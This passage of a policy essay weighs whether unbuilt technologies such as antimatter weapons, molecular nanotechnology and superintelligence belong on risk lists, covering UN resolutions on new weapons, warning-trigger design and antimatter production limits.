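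Talk of extinction may not hold people's attention anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This makes talk of extinction less likely to displace other public concerns, but it also weakens supporters' hope that naming a distant catastrophe will move people to act.

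### Credibility for the promoters

Nordmann and Rip noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethicists to study its predicted uses, and they thought the promoters had something to gain. A philosopher who asks whether mind-reading implants would violate privacy makes such implants seem more plausible, even if the philosopher wants to ban them. Jones adds that the people most inclined to argue this way often have a strong intellectual or emotional stake in the technology.

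The editors of *Nature* made a similar charge about AI, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). They claimed that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Price, a philosopher, thinks this is a dangerous way to treat a warning. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had predicted that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but NASA officials met the warning with open disdain, and the engineers' own managers then overruled them. Price observes that some of the people warning about AI are leading scientists in the field, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. An editor risks a far greater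 loss by wrongly dismissing them than by wrongly listening, so Price places the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the danger.

Nordmann holds that people who predict a danger must first produce evidence for it. Price's view is almost the reverse, and it is the stronger one where many well-informed people think a catastrophe is a serious possibility. A company's stake in a claim is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

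Price's rule is less helpful when specialists are not warning of a danger. He relies on expert judgement to exclude absurd threats of the Pascal's mugging kind, and few experts are warning governments about antimatter bombs. The rule also helps decide whether to take a danger seriously, but not how much to spend on it. On spending, Price proposes that the same institutions work on present and future AI risks together, since decisions made now may limit later choices.

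Giving credibility to a speculative technology can hurt related research as well as help it. Eric Drexler, who introduced the grey goo scenario in a 1986 book, later complained that fear of it was interfering with current nanotechnology research. King and colleagues argue that such fears can unfairly taint useful work that has little in common with the imagined machines.

The critics propose a closer look at feasibility. Jones relays a call by Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who studies arms control, for a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. The academy would have to put the technology on its agenda to do that. The critics therefore leave room for a list of claims to investigate, though they oppose listing those claims as established threats.

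### Claims that nobody can check

Nordmann and Rip complain that few institutions test predictions about nanotechnology or hold anyone to account for them. A dated forecast can be checked later. In 1999 Francis Collins, who then led the American genome institute, described how a 23-year-old in 2010 would take a battery of genetic tests and receive preventive drugs based on the results. King and colleagues could report in 2011 that medicine had not reached that point. Nobody can run such a check on the claim that a technology might exist one day, because it gives no date.

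Hansson (2020), in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, states this objection most precisely. He describes a "mere possibility argument" as one that moves from "A can lead to B" and "B must not happen" to "A must not happen". Such reasoning is sometimes sound. For example, nobody should put a newly made pistol to their head and pull the trigger for fun, because it may be loaded. But people can construct such arguments without limit. Any new device might turn out to help terrorists, and almost any action might set off a conflict that ends in war. Only a small selection of these possibilities therefore reaches public debate, and that selection may reflect which side has more money or passion.

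Hansson adds that fears can persist despite evidence against them. In 1974 scientists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The experiments resumed under agreed safeguards after a conference in February 1975. More than 40 years later, Hansson found activists still presenting genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown and potentially disastrous effects. A threat list that only grows could preserve old fears in the same way.

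Roache's third example is a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, which she cited as evidence that people take even extremely unlikely disasters seriously. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs did so, not that they were right. Physicists could also test the fear before they switched the collider on, because particles from space constantly strike the Earth at energies as high as the collider's or higher and have not destroyed it.

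Chemists dealt with another doomsday claim in much the same way. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into more of itself. Its alleged properties were highly implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. In the dropped pencil example, Ord and colleagues looked for a plausible mechanism. Hansson looks for both a plausible mechanism and evidence of the effect when deciding whether to dismiss a mere possibility.

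Assessors can therefore check some claims about a technology that does not exist, especially when the harm depends on physics or chemistry. They should apply the same scrutiny to confident claims that something is impossible. King and colleagues mention that scientists once declared cloning mammals impossible and wrongly thought that the adult brain could not replace any neurons.

Claims about superintelligence are harder to check in this way. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines two prominent warnings from that year, the *AI 2027* scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He traces both to a chain of three claims: AI will cause machine intelligence to grow explosively, the result will be a superintelligence, and its goals will conflict with human survival. Each claim is an "if" of the kind Nordmann worried about. But researchers can look for evidence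 on each one separately in the systems companies are building now, and they have to keep looking, because a judgement based on 2025 models may not hold for later ones.

### Naming a weapon may encourage someone to build it

Predictions can help make themselves true. Nordmann's example is Moore's Law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. It held for decades partly because the industry used it as a roadmap. He also cites the philosopher Petra Gehring, who argued that people help produce a future when they let predictions about it shape what they do today.

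For weapons, the fear is that one country's list of threats will lead another country to develop them. A government might learn of a promising weapon from the list, or conclude that a rival must already be working on it. In 1939, for example, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and that warning helped to start the American effort to build one.

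Roache's defence of speculation partly answers this objection, since people cannot steer research away from a harm that nobody has identified. This answer is strong when the idea is already public. Drexler's book on molecular nanotechnology has been on sale for decades, and anyone who wants to build superintelligence has already heard of it. If listing a risk would reveal a new idea or useful technical details, the answer is weak, but the compilers can keep the details confidential or describe the kind of harm without explaining how to cause it.

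Moore's Law is also an imperfect parallel. Chipmakers already had working products, a method for improving them and customers for each new generation, so they could use a shared target to set their pace. Listing a threat gives a government none of those things. It might persuade officials to fund research on a weapon that nobody knows how to make, but it would not show them how to make it.

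## The middle view: watch such technologies without ranking them

An institution can follow an unbuilt technology without rating how likely or serious its danger is. People who favour this approach would keep a watch list of technologies, with the reason for worrying about each, separate from a ranked list, such as a national risk register, where each entry has a likelihood and an impact. A technology would move from the watch list to the ranked list when it met conditions the compilers had set in advance.

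This approach partly satisfies both sides. Supporters of listing get a named hazard and someone responsible for following it, while opponents get some assurance that officials won't rank grey goo against pandemics and nuclear war based on a thought experiment. It is also cheap, since a horizon-scanning group like the one Britain's Royal Society proposed in 2004 needs only some specialists and regular meetings.

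The weakness of this view is that if nobody specifies the conditions, a technology can stay under review for decades without anyone deciding whether it is dangerous.

### Examining the vision before the ethics

Nordmann complained that ethicists discussed remote prospects as if they were coming. Some philosophers of technology accepted much of this but thought speculation still had a place if someone first examined its assumptions. On this view, there is little point in asking whether mind-reading implants would violate privacy until people know how much of the idea is guesswork.

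To decide what to watch, an assessor breaks a predicted technology into its parts. One example is the prediction that an army will one day use antimatter bombs. Physicists know that antimatter releases energy when it meets matter. The claim that they will learn to make it much more cheaply is an extrapolation. The prediction also assumes that some government will keep paying for the work and that somebody will invent a container that soldiers can safely carry. The container is assumed mainly because the prediction fails without it. The weakest of these parts are the obvious ones to watch.

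The same philosophers distinguished this work from applied ethics, which advises people on decisions they actually face. They saw it as exploration, which can clarify what a vision means and how well founded it is. A watch-list entry has a similarly modest role, recording a possibility and the doubts about it without recommending a law.

How much an assessor can learn about a technology depends partly on how far work on it has gone. Brey (2012), a philosopher at the University of Twente, distinguishes research, which concerns basic techniques and principles, from development, in which engineers design and make particular devices. During research, people may know nothing about the devices that will result, so ethical reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative". The start of development is therefore a natural time to reassess a technology. This timing works less well for AI,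 because the same companies do research and development together.

"Anticipatory governance" is a broader programme for managing a technology while people can still change it. Scholars at Arizona State University developed it in the 2000s, largely around nanotechnology. It combines foresight, public discussion and collaboration between laboratory scientists and social scientists. Foresight here means preparing for several plausible futures rather than relying on one, which partly avoids Collingridge's objection that predictions fail. Social scientists who work in a laboratory may also notice a change in the direction of research long before a government committee does. But they are unlikely to get access to a secret weapons programme, and the approach provides no general rule for when assessors should start ranking a technology instead of only watching it.

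### From the 1948 definition to "identified types"

The United Nations has the longest experience of watching for weapons that do not yet exist. In 1948 its Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction in order to exclude them from its remit. The definition covered atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect".

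That last category covers weapons nobody had thought of in 1948, because it depends on what a weapon does rather than how it works. A large enough antimatter bomb would qualify, and so would a self-copying robot that someone released to kill millions of people. The category does not cover accidents. Grey goo that escaped from a factory would be a catastrophe but not a weapon, and the same goes for a superintelligence that pursued faulty goals its builders never intended. The definition also leaves open how much destruction counts as comparable, and it does not prohibit anything.

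In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty to prohibit new types of weapons of mass destruction, and the General Assembly passed the first of many resolutions on the subject. Western governments objected that the proposal did not make clear what it would ban. In a revised draft of 1977, the Soviet Union gave four examples: radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and devices that would injure people with particle beams, infrasound or electromagnetic radiation.

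At a special session on disarmament in 1978, the Assembly adopted a compromise. Governments would pursue a prohibition of new types of weapons and keep the question under review, but they could also conclude separate agreements on particular weapons as they were identified. Some resolutions in the 1980s added a group of experts that would meet periodically and a moratorium on developing any new type once it was identified.

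The UN General Assembly later asked for less. Its 1993 resolution, adopted without a vote, requested a review "with expert assistance, as appropriate". *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1996) drops the reference to experts. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, to keep the matter under review and to recommend negotiations "when necessary" on "identified types of such weapons". It imposes no moratorium and does not assign anyone to identify such weapons.

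Belarus has sponsored the resolution since 1996, and the UN General Assembly has returned to it every three years. The 2017 resolution makes the same requests of the Conference as the 1996 one. Researchers greatly advanced AI and gene editing over that period, but the Assembly added no examples of what to watch.

The resolutions of 1996 and 2017 and the 2020 draft do not mention antimatter, molecular nanotechnology or artificial superintelligence. The only specific weapons they mention are radiological ones, in the title of the Conference's agenda item. Antimatter was not among the four Soviet examples either. A delegate may have raised it in debate, but the Assembly did not make it a subject for review.

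### Who votes against a review

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 180 votes to 3, with 1 abstention. In the November 2020 vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, 170 countries supported it and Israel, Ukraine and the United States opposed it, according to the Assembly's report.

The report gives no reasons for these votes. The American vote is consistent with the old Western objection to prohibiting weapons that nobody can describe, but that objection cannot fully explain it, since Britain, France and Germany voted in favour. Ukraine may have objected more to the sponsors than to the text. Belarus had introduced the text, and Russia, which had annexed Crimea in 2014, co-sponsored it.

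The resolution returned at the Assembly's 81st session, where the First Committee adopted it on 2 November 2026 with 177 votes in favour, according to ОНТ's *В ООН приняли белорусскую резолюцию о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), a Belarusian television report. China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia were among the 20 co-sponsors. The full Assembly takes the final vote on the committee's texts, usually in December. In SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*, the Belarusian Foreign Ministry says the vote total demonstrates the initiative's importance.

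The total is weak evidence of that, because a government gives up nothing by voting for a review. Support has been lower when the Assembly has considered a particular use of technology. In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Six of the eight opponents had voted for the general resolution in 2020: Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, North Korea and Russia.

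### A general ban or one weapon at a time

Belarus still wants a general treaty. Belskaya (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*, told the Conference on Disarmament that a convention would provide a legal basis for banning new types of weapons "before their production becomes a reality". The proposal applies the argument from timing, since a government can renounce a weapon most easily before its armed forces depend on it. A general rule would also cover each new weapon from the day someone thought of it, so negotiators would not have to wait for the weapon to appear and then start late.

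Western governments have answered since the 1970s that a treaty has to say what it prohibits. Inspectors cannot look for an unspecified device. A government could also evade a vague ban by denying that its new weapon was a new type, or use the ban to challenge a rival's civilian research. For example, laboratories trap antiprotons for ordinary physics research, but an antimatter weapon would need some of the same techniques. When a treaty covers a particular weapon, negotiators can define it and decide which civilian uses to protect. Governments did this in 1995, when they agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such weapons widely.

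The objection about definition and inspection is a convincing argument against a binding treaty but a much weaker one against watching, because a reviewing body can follow a vaguely described danger and make the description more precise as it learns more.

Negotiating over one weapon at a time has also failed at times. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty on radiological weapons in 1979, but the negotiators in Geneva never finished one. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have advanced while diplomats discuss them. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee passed a resolution on them for the third year running, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the resolution asked states to complete the elements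 of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations". Support has since reached 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Both approaches also depend on a forum that can act. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. Belskaya herself regretted that it could not do its job. If the Assembly's review identified a new weapon, the Conference would be responsible for the next step and might not take it.

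### What would count as a trigger

"When necessary" is a poor trigger because governments can always disagree about whether the moment has come. A usable trigger specifies an event that outsiders can observe, someone who must report it, and a consequence that follows automatically. The consequence can be modest, such as requiring assessors to score the technology within a year or publish their reasons for refusing.

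Three kinds of event are plausible candidates.

| Trigger | What assessors would look for | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated mechanism | Independent laboratories reproduce the step that critics had doubted | The remaining steps may be quick, or may be impossible |
| Production rate | Output reaches a stated fraction of a dangerous amount | Output may jump, or producers may hide it |
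| Funded programme | A government or company commits serious money to building the technology | Sponsors also pay for things that never work |

A demonstrated mechanism is the best evidence that a technology is possible. A dispute over hafnium shows why independent laboratories should have to confirm it. In 1999 physicists led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that they had used a dental X-ray machine to release energy stored in the nuclei of a rare form of the metal. If they were right, a small but very powerful bomb might have been possible. A team that included physicists from Argonne National Laboratory then tried far more intense X-rays and saw no such effect. The US Defense Department nevertheless funded further work. Requiring replication would have kept the hafnium bomb on the watch list, even though a trigger based on funding would have moved it to a ranked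 list.

Funding shows that somebody capable intends to build the technology, which a laboratory result cannot show. It is also often visible earlier, since sponsors pay for the work before anyone gets a result. Funding alone is therefore a good reason to order a feasibility study, but not to assign a probability.

A production rate is a useful trigger only when the danger depends on accumulating something. It suits antimatter, because a bomb would require enough of the material. For molecular nanotechnology, the doubtful step is whether a machine could build a wide range of objects molecule by molecule, so assessors should watch for a demonstration of that. Superintelligence has already met the funding condition, so anyone who accepts funding as a trigger for further assessment can't keep superintelligence on the watch list merely because it does not yet exist.

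Assessors could use Brey's distinction between research and development to set two triggers. A technology's move into development would lead to a study, and a working device would lead to a ranking. Assessors should also set conditions for removing an entry, such as its central mechanism failing several independent tests. Otherwise, old fears would stay on the watch list in the way Hansson described.

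### When the warning is too short

The main objection to waiting for a trigger is that it may come too late. Whether it does depends on several delays. Write W for the time between the trigger and the first dangerous use, R for the longest wait until the next review, L for the time officials take to decide, and D for the time needed to build a defence. Watching is safe only if

W ≥ R + L + D

Suppose that reviews take place every three years, as they do in the General Assembly, that governments take two years to decide and that a defence takes ten. The trigger must then come at least 15 years before the danger.

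Assessors can estimate how much warning a production trigger would give. If output grows at a steady rate, the warning time equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the threshold and the dangerous level. The table gives this time in years.

| Threshold, as a share of dangerous output | Output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
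| One thousandth | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| One millionth | 10 | 20 | 40 |

If output doubles every year, a threshold that gives 15 years' warning has to be about one 33,000th of the dangerous level. Reviewing the technology every year instead of every three would shorten the required warning to 13 years and allow a threshold four times higher. Frequent reviews are therefore an easy way to avoid setting off the trigger too early.

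The calculation fails if growth is not steady. A machine that copies itself is the extreme case. If each machine made a copy every hour, one would become more than a billion in 30 hours, given enough material and energy. No production figure would give useful warning, so the trigger would have to be a demonstration well before anyone completed the first machine.

Nuclear weapons offer a historical test of this view. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which each neutron that struck an atom would release more than one new neutron, but he knew of no element that would do this. A sensible watch list in 1935 might have included the idea, conditional on the discovery of such an element. Chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission in December 1938, and by the spring of 1939 physicists in Paris had shown that it released extra neutrons. These openly published results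 met the condition a little over six years before the first bomb test.

The other triggers would have worked badly. The United States began its full-scale bomb programme in 1942 and was producing material for weapons by 1944, but it kept both secret. Even after the 1939 discovery, a body meeting every three years would have met only two or three times before the test. Six years was enough to build a bomb, and nobody has since found a complete defence against nuclear weapons.

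Secrecy can itself be a signal, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A reviewing body could likewise treat the sudden disappearance of a research topic from the journals as a reason for an early review.

Advocates of watching can answer much of the objection by setting triggers earlier and attaching inexpensive actions to them. But a very early trigger will produce more false alarms, and if it is early enough, the technology will go straight onto the ranked list, which is what opponents wanted to avoid. Assessors would have to score it while they still knew almost nothing about it.

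A government can avoid that by funding research on defences while the technology is still on its watch list. If a defence would take 20 years to develop and the most optimistic estimate of the warning is ten, a government that waits for the trigger should expect at least ten years without protection.

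## Antimatter weapons: allowed by physics, with no way to make enough

The laws of physics allow antimatter weapons. Physicists have made antimatter for decades, and they can calculate the energy of an antimatter explosion with a formula from school physics. Antimatter weapons would belong on a threat list if physical possibility were the only requirement, but no one can make enough antimatter to build one. Making one gram would take about 600 million years at the fastest rate any laboratory has reached.

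### The energy in a gram

When a gram of antimatter meets a gram of matter, both disappear and their whole mass turns into energy. Einstein's formula gives the amount, with the mass in kilograms and the speed of light in metres per second:

E = mc² = 0.002 × (3 × 10⁸)² = 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules

A kiloton of TNT releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so the explosion from a gram of antimatter would equal about 43 kilotons. The calculation comes from CERN's *Angels and Demons*, a web page for readers of Dan Brown's thriller of the same name, in which antimatter is stolen from CERN. In *Antimatter*, Gato-Rivera (2024) equates a gram to almost three Hiroshima bombs of 15 kilotons each.

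A bomb of that size could wreck a city, but it would fall far short of a global catastrophe. Matching a one-megaton hydrogen bomb would take about 23 grams of antimatter. The likelihood of such a weapon depends on whether anyone could make enough.

### How long a gram would take

Nature offers no deposits of antimatter, so someone has to make every particle. CERN fires protons at a metal target, and a few of the collisions produce antiprotons, the antimatter counterparts of protons. CERN's *Antimatter* gives the current supply to experiments as about 400 million antiprotons an hour. In a year of non-stop running, that would come to

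400 million × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹²

or 3.5 trillion antiprotons. A gram contains about 6 × 10²³ of them, so it would take roughly 170 billion years, or 12 times the age of the universe. The experiments capture only about a tenth of what they receive, which would raise the figure to 1.7 trillion years.

On the same page, CERN says a year of non-stop running produces 300 billion antiprotons, but at its hourly rate that would take about a month, and a year would produce about 3.5 trillion. CERN's energy figure for a year's antiprotons, about 500 joules, or enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds, supports the larger total. The mass of 3.5 trillion antiprotons is equivalent to about 500 joules, and that of 300 billion to only 45.

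Older estimates are much shorter.

| Basis of the estimate | Antiprotons a year | Time to make a gram |
|---|---:|---:|
| CERN's current hourly rate | 3.5 × 10¹² | 170 billion years |
| Gato-Rivera's estimate for CERN | 10¹³ | 60 billion years |
| CERN's 2004 calculation | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2 billion years |
| CERN's accelerators making nothing else | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 billion years |
| Fermilab's antiproton source | 10¹⁵ | 600 million years |

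The 2004 calculation assumes that CERN makes 10 million antiprotons a second, about 90 times the rate at which experiments now receive them. The estimate of one billion years, from CERN's *Making antimatter*, assumes a theoretical maximum output of a billionth of a gram a year, with CERN's accelerators used for nothing else. Both estimates are based on production, whereas the current hourly rate includes only the antiprotons that CERN has slowed down and delivered.

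The CERN physicist Rolf Landua gave an even shorter time, 100 million years, in an interview CERN published in 2005. He assumed the laboratory could make 10 nanograms a year, although CERN says it has made less than that in its entire history.

Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, had the largest antiproton source ever built, which supplied the Tevatron accelerator until the Tevatron closed in 2011. CERN now delivers less than a hundredth of what Fermilab made, so antiproton production has fallen.

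### What a gram would cost in energy

Blumer, Ohayon and Crivelli (2024), in *Production and study of antideuterium with the GBAR beamline*, give the figures needed to work out the energy cost. CERN sends 1.8 × 10¹³ protons at the target in each pulse, each with an energy of 26 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit equal to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. From the debris it collects about 5 × 10⁷ antiprotons. The cost then follows in three steps:

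1. The protons in one pulse carry about 75,000 joules.
2. Dividing by 5 × 10⁷ gives 0.0015 joules for each antiproton.
3. Multiplying by 6 × 10²³ gives 9 × 10²⁰ joules for a gram.

The world's energy supply in 2025 was just over 6 × 10²⁰ joules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Making a gram of antiprotons would therefore take about a year and a half of the world's energy supply, and the explosion would release one five-millionth of that energy.

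That counts only the energy in the proton beam. Accelerators also need power for their magnets, cooling and other equipment, and CERN loses more antiprotons after collecting them. CERN has estimated the total energy needed at 25 million billion kilowatt-hours, or about 150 years of the world's current energy supply, at a cost of more than a million billion euros.

The laws of physics would allow antimatter to be made with far less energy than current methods use. Since energy turns into equal amounts of matter and antimatter, making a gram of antimatter requires at least 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in about two days. Nearly all the energy used beyond that minimum is wasted, and some of the waste might be avoidable. In *Antimatter weapons (1946-1986)*, Gsponer and Hurni put the best proton energy for a fixed target at about 120 GeV, at which fewer than one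 collision in thirty produces an antiproton. If engineers could keep every antiproton, the beam energy needed for a gram would fall to roughly five hours of the world's energy supply.

Nobody knows how to make enough antimatter for a weapon. The antiprotons fly off in many directions at close to the speed of light, and CERN compares collecting them to watering a flowerpot with a sprinkler that sprays the whole garden. CERN answers "No" when asked whether anyone can make an antimatter bomb. That answer is sound for known methods but does not rule out an unknown one, so an assessor who accepts Ord and colleagues' point that experts can be mistaken should put the probability very low but not at zero.

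The atomic bomb is a misleading precedent for antimatter weapons. Uranium already contains its energy when it is mined, and a chain reaction releases that energy. Anyone making antimatter has to supply all the energy first, and no known reaction turns a small stock of antimatter into a larger one.

### Forty years of military interest

Armed forces have looked into antimatter anyway. From 1983 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied its possible uses for the US Air Force. In the published version, *Concepts, Problems, and Opportunities for Use of Annihilation Energy*, Augenstein (1985) treated production and storage as unsolved problems. He proposed a short research programme to find out whether any application was feasible before the government committed itself to expanding production, which was close to the middle view. RAND also hosted a four-day workshop on antiprotons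 in October 1987. The *Proceedings of the Antiproton Science and Technology Workshop*, edited by Augenstein, Mills and colleagues (1988), run to 753 pages.

In 1985, Gsponer and Hurni, two researchers at an independent institute in Geneva, calculated that about a microgram of antimatter could set off a thermonuclear explosion. A microgram has the energy of only 43 kilograms of TNT, but it would replace the plutonium in a hydrogen bomb, and the fusion fuel would supply most of the energy. This claim matters most for a threat list because, if they were right, a weapon would need only about a millionth of a gram of antimatter.

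Even that amount is far out of reach, so nobody has been able to test the microgram claim. Gsponer and Hurni thought a military programme would need at least 10¹³ antiprotons a second, or a little over a microgram a day. They put this at a million times CERN's rate in 1986, and it is about 90 million times the rate at which CERN now delivers antiprotons. At today's rate, one microgram would take about 170,000 years. At CERN's present energy use per antiproton, producing 10¹³ a second would require 15 gigawatts in the proton beam alone, as much as 15 large nuclear reactors generate.

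Interest revived in the 2000s with positrons, the antimatter counterparts of electrons. A gram of positrons would release as much energy as a gram of antiprotons, and positrons are much easier to make. Davidson (2004) reported in the *San Francisco Chronicle* article *Air Force pursuing antimatter weapons* that the US Air Force had given one small company $3.7 million for positron research. An Air Force official had spoken publicly about the work that March, but the Air Force forbade its employees to discuss it after the newspaper's first enquiry.

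Something similar had happened in 1986, when scientists from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory withdrew from a conference in Madrid ten days before it began. Gsponer and Hurni concluded that the American authorities had recognised the military importance of antimatter. The withdrawal is ambiguous evidence, because officials may hide a programme that is succeeding or one that merely embarrasses them. A reviewing body that treated silence as a warning would have had good reason to reassess antimatter weapons on both occasions, but it would have learned more from the state of antimatter production than from the secrecy.

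*Positron Aerospace Propulsion* (2010), a study of aircraft and rockets for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, considers what would follow if laboratories could make 10¹⁶ positrons a second within ten years. Even at that rate, making a gram would take about 3,500 years. By the study's calculations, ordinary traps could hold at most tens of picograms, millions of times less than the 100 micrograms at which practical uses would begin.

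The study's alternative was to store positronium, a short-lived pairing of a positron and an electron. Experimenters at the company the Air Force had funded reported keeping it for up to 10 microseconds. Useful storage would have to last months, and even one month is about 260 billion times as long as 10 microseconds. The author nevertheless concluded that "very long lifetimes are but a matter of engineering". Nordmann criticised this kind of leap from physical possibility to engineering.

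### Ninety-two antiprotons on a lorry

Physicists working on antimatter have also made poor forecasts. In October 1985 CERN's research director, Robert Klapisch, pointed out that the capacity to make and store antiprotons had grown by eleven orders of magnitude, or 100 billion times, in the 30 years since their discovery. He thought nobody could rule out another twelve orders within two or three decades. He also predicted that in three or four years CERN could put 10⁸ or 10⁹ antiprotons in a container and send them by lorry to another laboratory.

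CERN first moved trapped antiprotons by lorry on 24 March 2026, according to the CERN Courier's *Antimatter hits the road* (2026). That was some 37 years later than Klapisch had suggested. Physicists from BASE, a collaboration that compares protons with antiprotons, drove 92 antiprotons about eight kilometres around the CERN site in half an hour without losing any. Prisma++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026) reports that they later kept antiprotons in the portable trap for more than a month.

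The comparison with Klapisch's forecast is a little unfair, because BASE needed only a few antiprotons, which its members want to take to quieter laboratories and measure more precisely. If all 92 had met ordinary matter, they would have released about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the energy released by tapping a phone screen.

The journey was still an advance in storage. Antiprotons have to be kept away from all ordinary matter, including the gas left in a vacuum chamber. BASE physicist Christian Smorra told Duncombe (2026), in *What the truck*, that an antiproton lasts about a second in a standard vacuum. Lasting several months requires a pressure ten million times lower, and BASE achieved an even lower one in a trap it could load, move and unload. However, the equipment weighed about a tonne and could run on its own for only four hours, according to CERN, while the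 intended trip to Düsseldorf takes at least ten.

None of this brings a weapon much closer, because better vacuums do not solve the problem of quantity. Antiprotons repel one another because they have the same electric charge, so storing more of them requires a bigger trap and stronger fields. CERN's biggest traps hold about a billion antiprotons each, and storing a gram would take 600 trillion such traps. Combining antiprotons with positrons produces antihydrogen, which has no charge but is harder to hold. CERN estimates that current technology could store up to 100,000 antihydrogen atoms.

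### What such a weapon would add

Even if someone solved all these problems, an antimatter bomb would only do what weapons held by nine countries already do. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft. If each deployed warhead yielded only 100 kilotons, matching their combined yield would take more than 9 kilograms of antimatter. Landua asked in CERN's interview why anyone would build a 20-kiloton antimatter bomb when the superpowers had hydrogen bombs a thousand times more powerful.

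His question is a strong argument against ranking antimatter weapons highly. An assessor should count the extra harm a new weapon makes possible, and most of the harm antimatter weapons could do is already possible. A government with the money and electricity to make grams of antimatter could obtain ordinary nuclear weapons much more easily.

Such weapons might still make matters worse in two ways. First, leaders might be more willing to use them. A positron bomb would leave little or no radioactive fallout, and the historian George Dyson told Davidson that "clean" nuclear weapons are more dangerous than dirty ones because people are more likely to use them. Retaliation and the destruction itself also deter leaders from using nuclear weapons, but removing fallout could plausibly matter.

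The second objection concerns arms control. Gsponer and Hurni feared that a hydrogen bomb without plutonium would escape treaties written around fissile materials, leaving any capable country free to build one. Inspectors rely heavily on tracking uranium and plutonium. But a country would also need an antimatter factory. With present methods, that would be an enormous accelerator with its own power stations, which would be harder to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. The objection would become serious if someone found a compact and efficient way to make antimatter.

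### What would justify a listing

A catalogue of conceivable dangers can include antimatter weapons because they are physically possible, provided the entry explains that nobody can make enough antimatter to build one. Physical possibility alone does not justify ranking them, because assessors have no defensible minimum probability for them and the weapons would add little to existing arsenals.

Production is easy to measure, so assessors can decide in advance what level of output would change that judgement. The cautious choice is to assume that Gsponer and Hurni were right and treat 10¹³ antiprotons a second as the dangerous rate. If output doubled every year, a threshold of about 1/33,000 of that rate would give 15 years' warning, as in the earlier calculation. That threshold is roughly 10¹⁶ antiprotons a year, about 2,700 times what CERN could now deliver and ten times what Fermilab made.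 For positrons, to which the microgram claim does not apply, a dangerous rate of one gram a year would put the threshold at about 30 micrograms a year.

Storage also needs a threshold, because antimatter is unusable if it is lost as fast as it is produced. A reasonable threshold is one portable container holding 10¹³ antiprotons, the top of the range that Gsponer and Hurni expected for transportable traps in 1986. The largest traps today hold a ten-thousandth of that.

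Assessors should commission a feasibility study if a laboratory passes either threshold, and add antimatter weapons to the ranked list if laboratories pass both. These figures assume steady growth from existing methods, so assessors should also commission a study as soon as someone demonstrates an entirely new way to make antimatter, or to collect most of what the collisions produce, however small the first yield.

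## Molecular nanotechnology: a proposed route that most experts doubted

Specialists have disagreed about molecular nanotechnology for decades, whereas physicists agree about why nobody can build an antimatter weapon. The engineer Eric Drexler has published a route to molecular nanotechnology, but most of the chemists and physicists who answered him doubted that it would work. An assessor who isn't a chemist can't settle that argument, but can find out which steps the critics doubt and which dangers depend on those steps.

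### How Drexler's machines would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules move about at random in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposed that machines should instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places, a method he calls mechanosynthesis. It would go roughly like this:

1. A conveyor carries a small reactive molecule to the tip of a tiny mechanical arm.
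2. The arm presses the molecule against a chosen spot on the object under construction.
3. The molecule bonds to that spot, because the machine keeps it away from everything else it could react with.
4. The arm twists or pulls to break its own hold on the molecule, then goes back for another.
5. Larger arms join the finished parts into bigger ones until the product is large enough to use.

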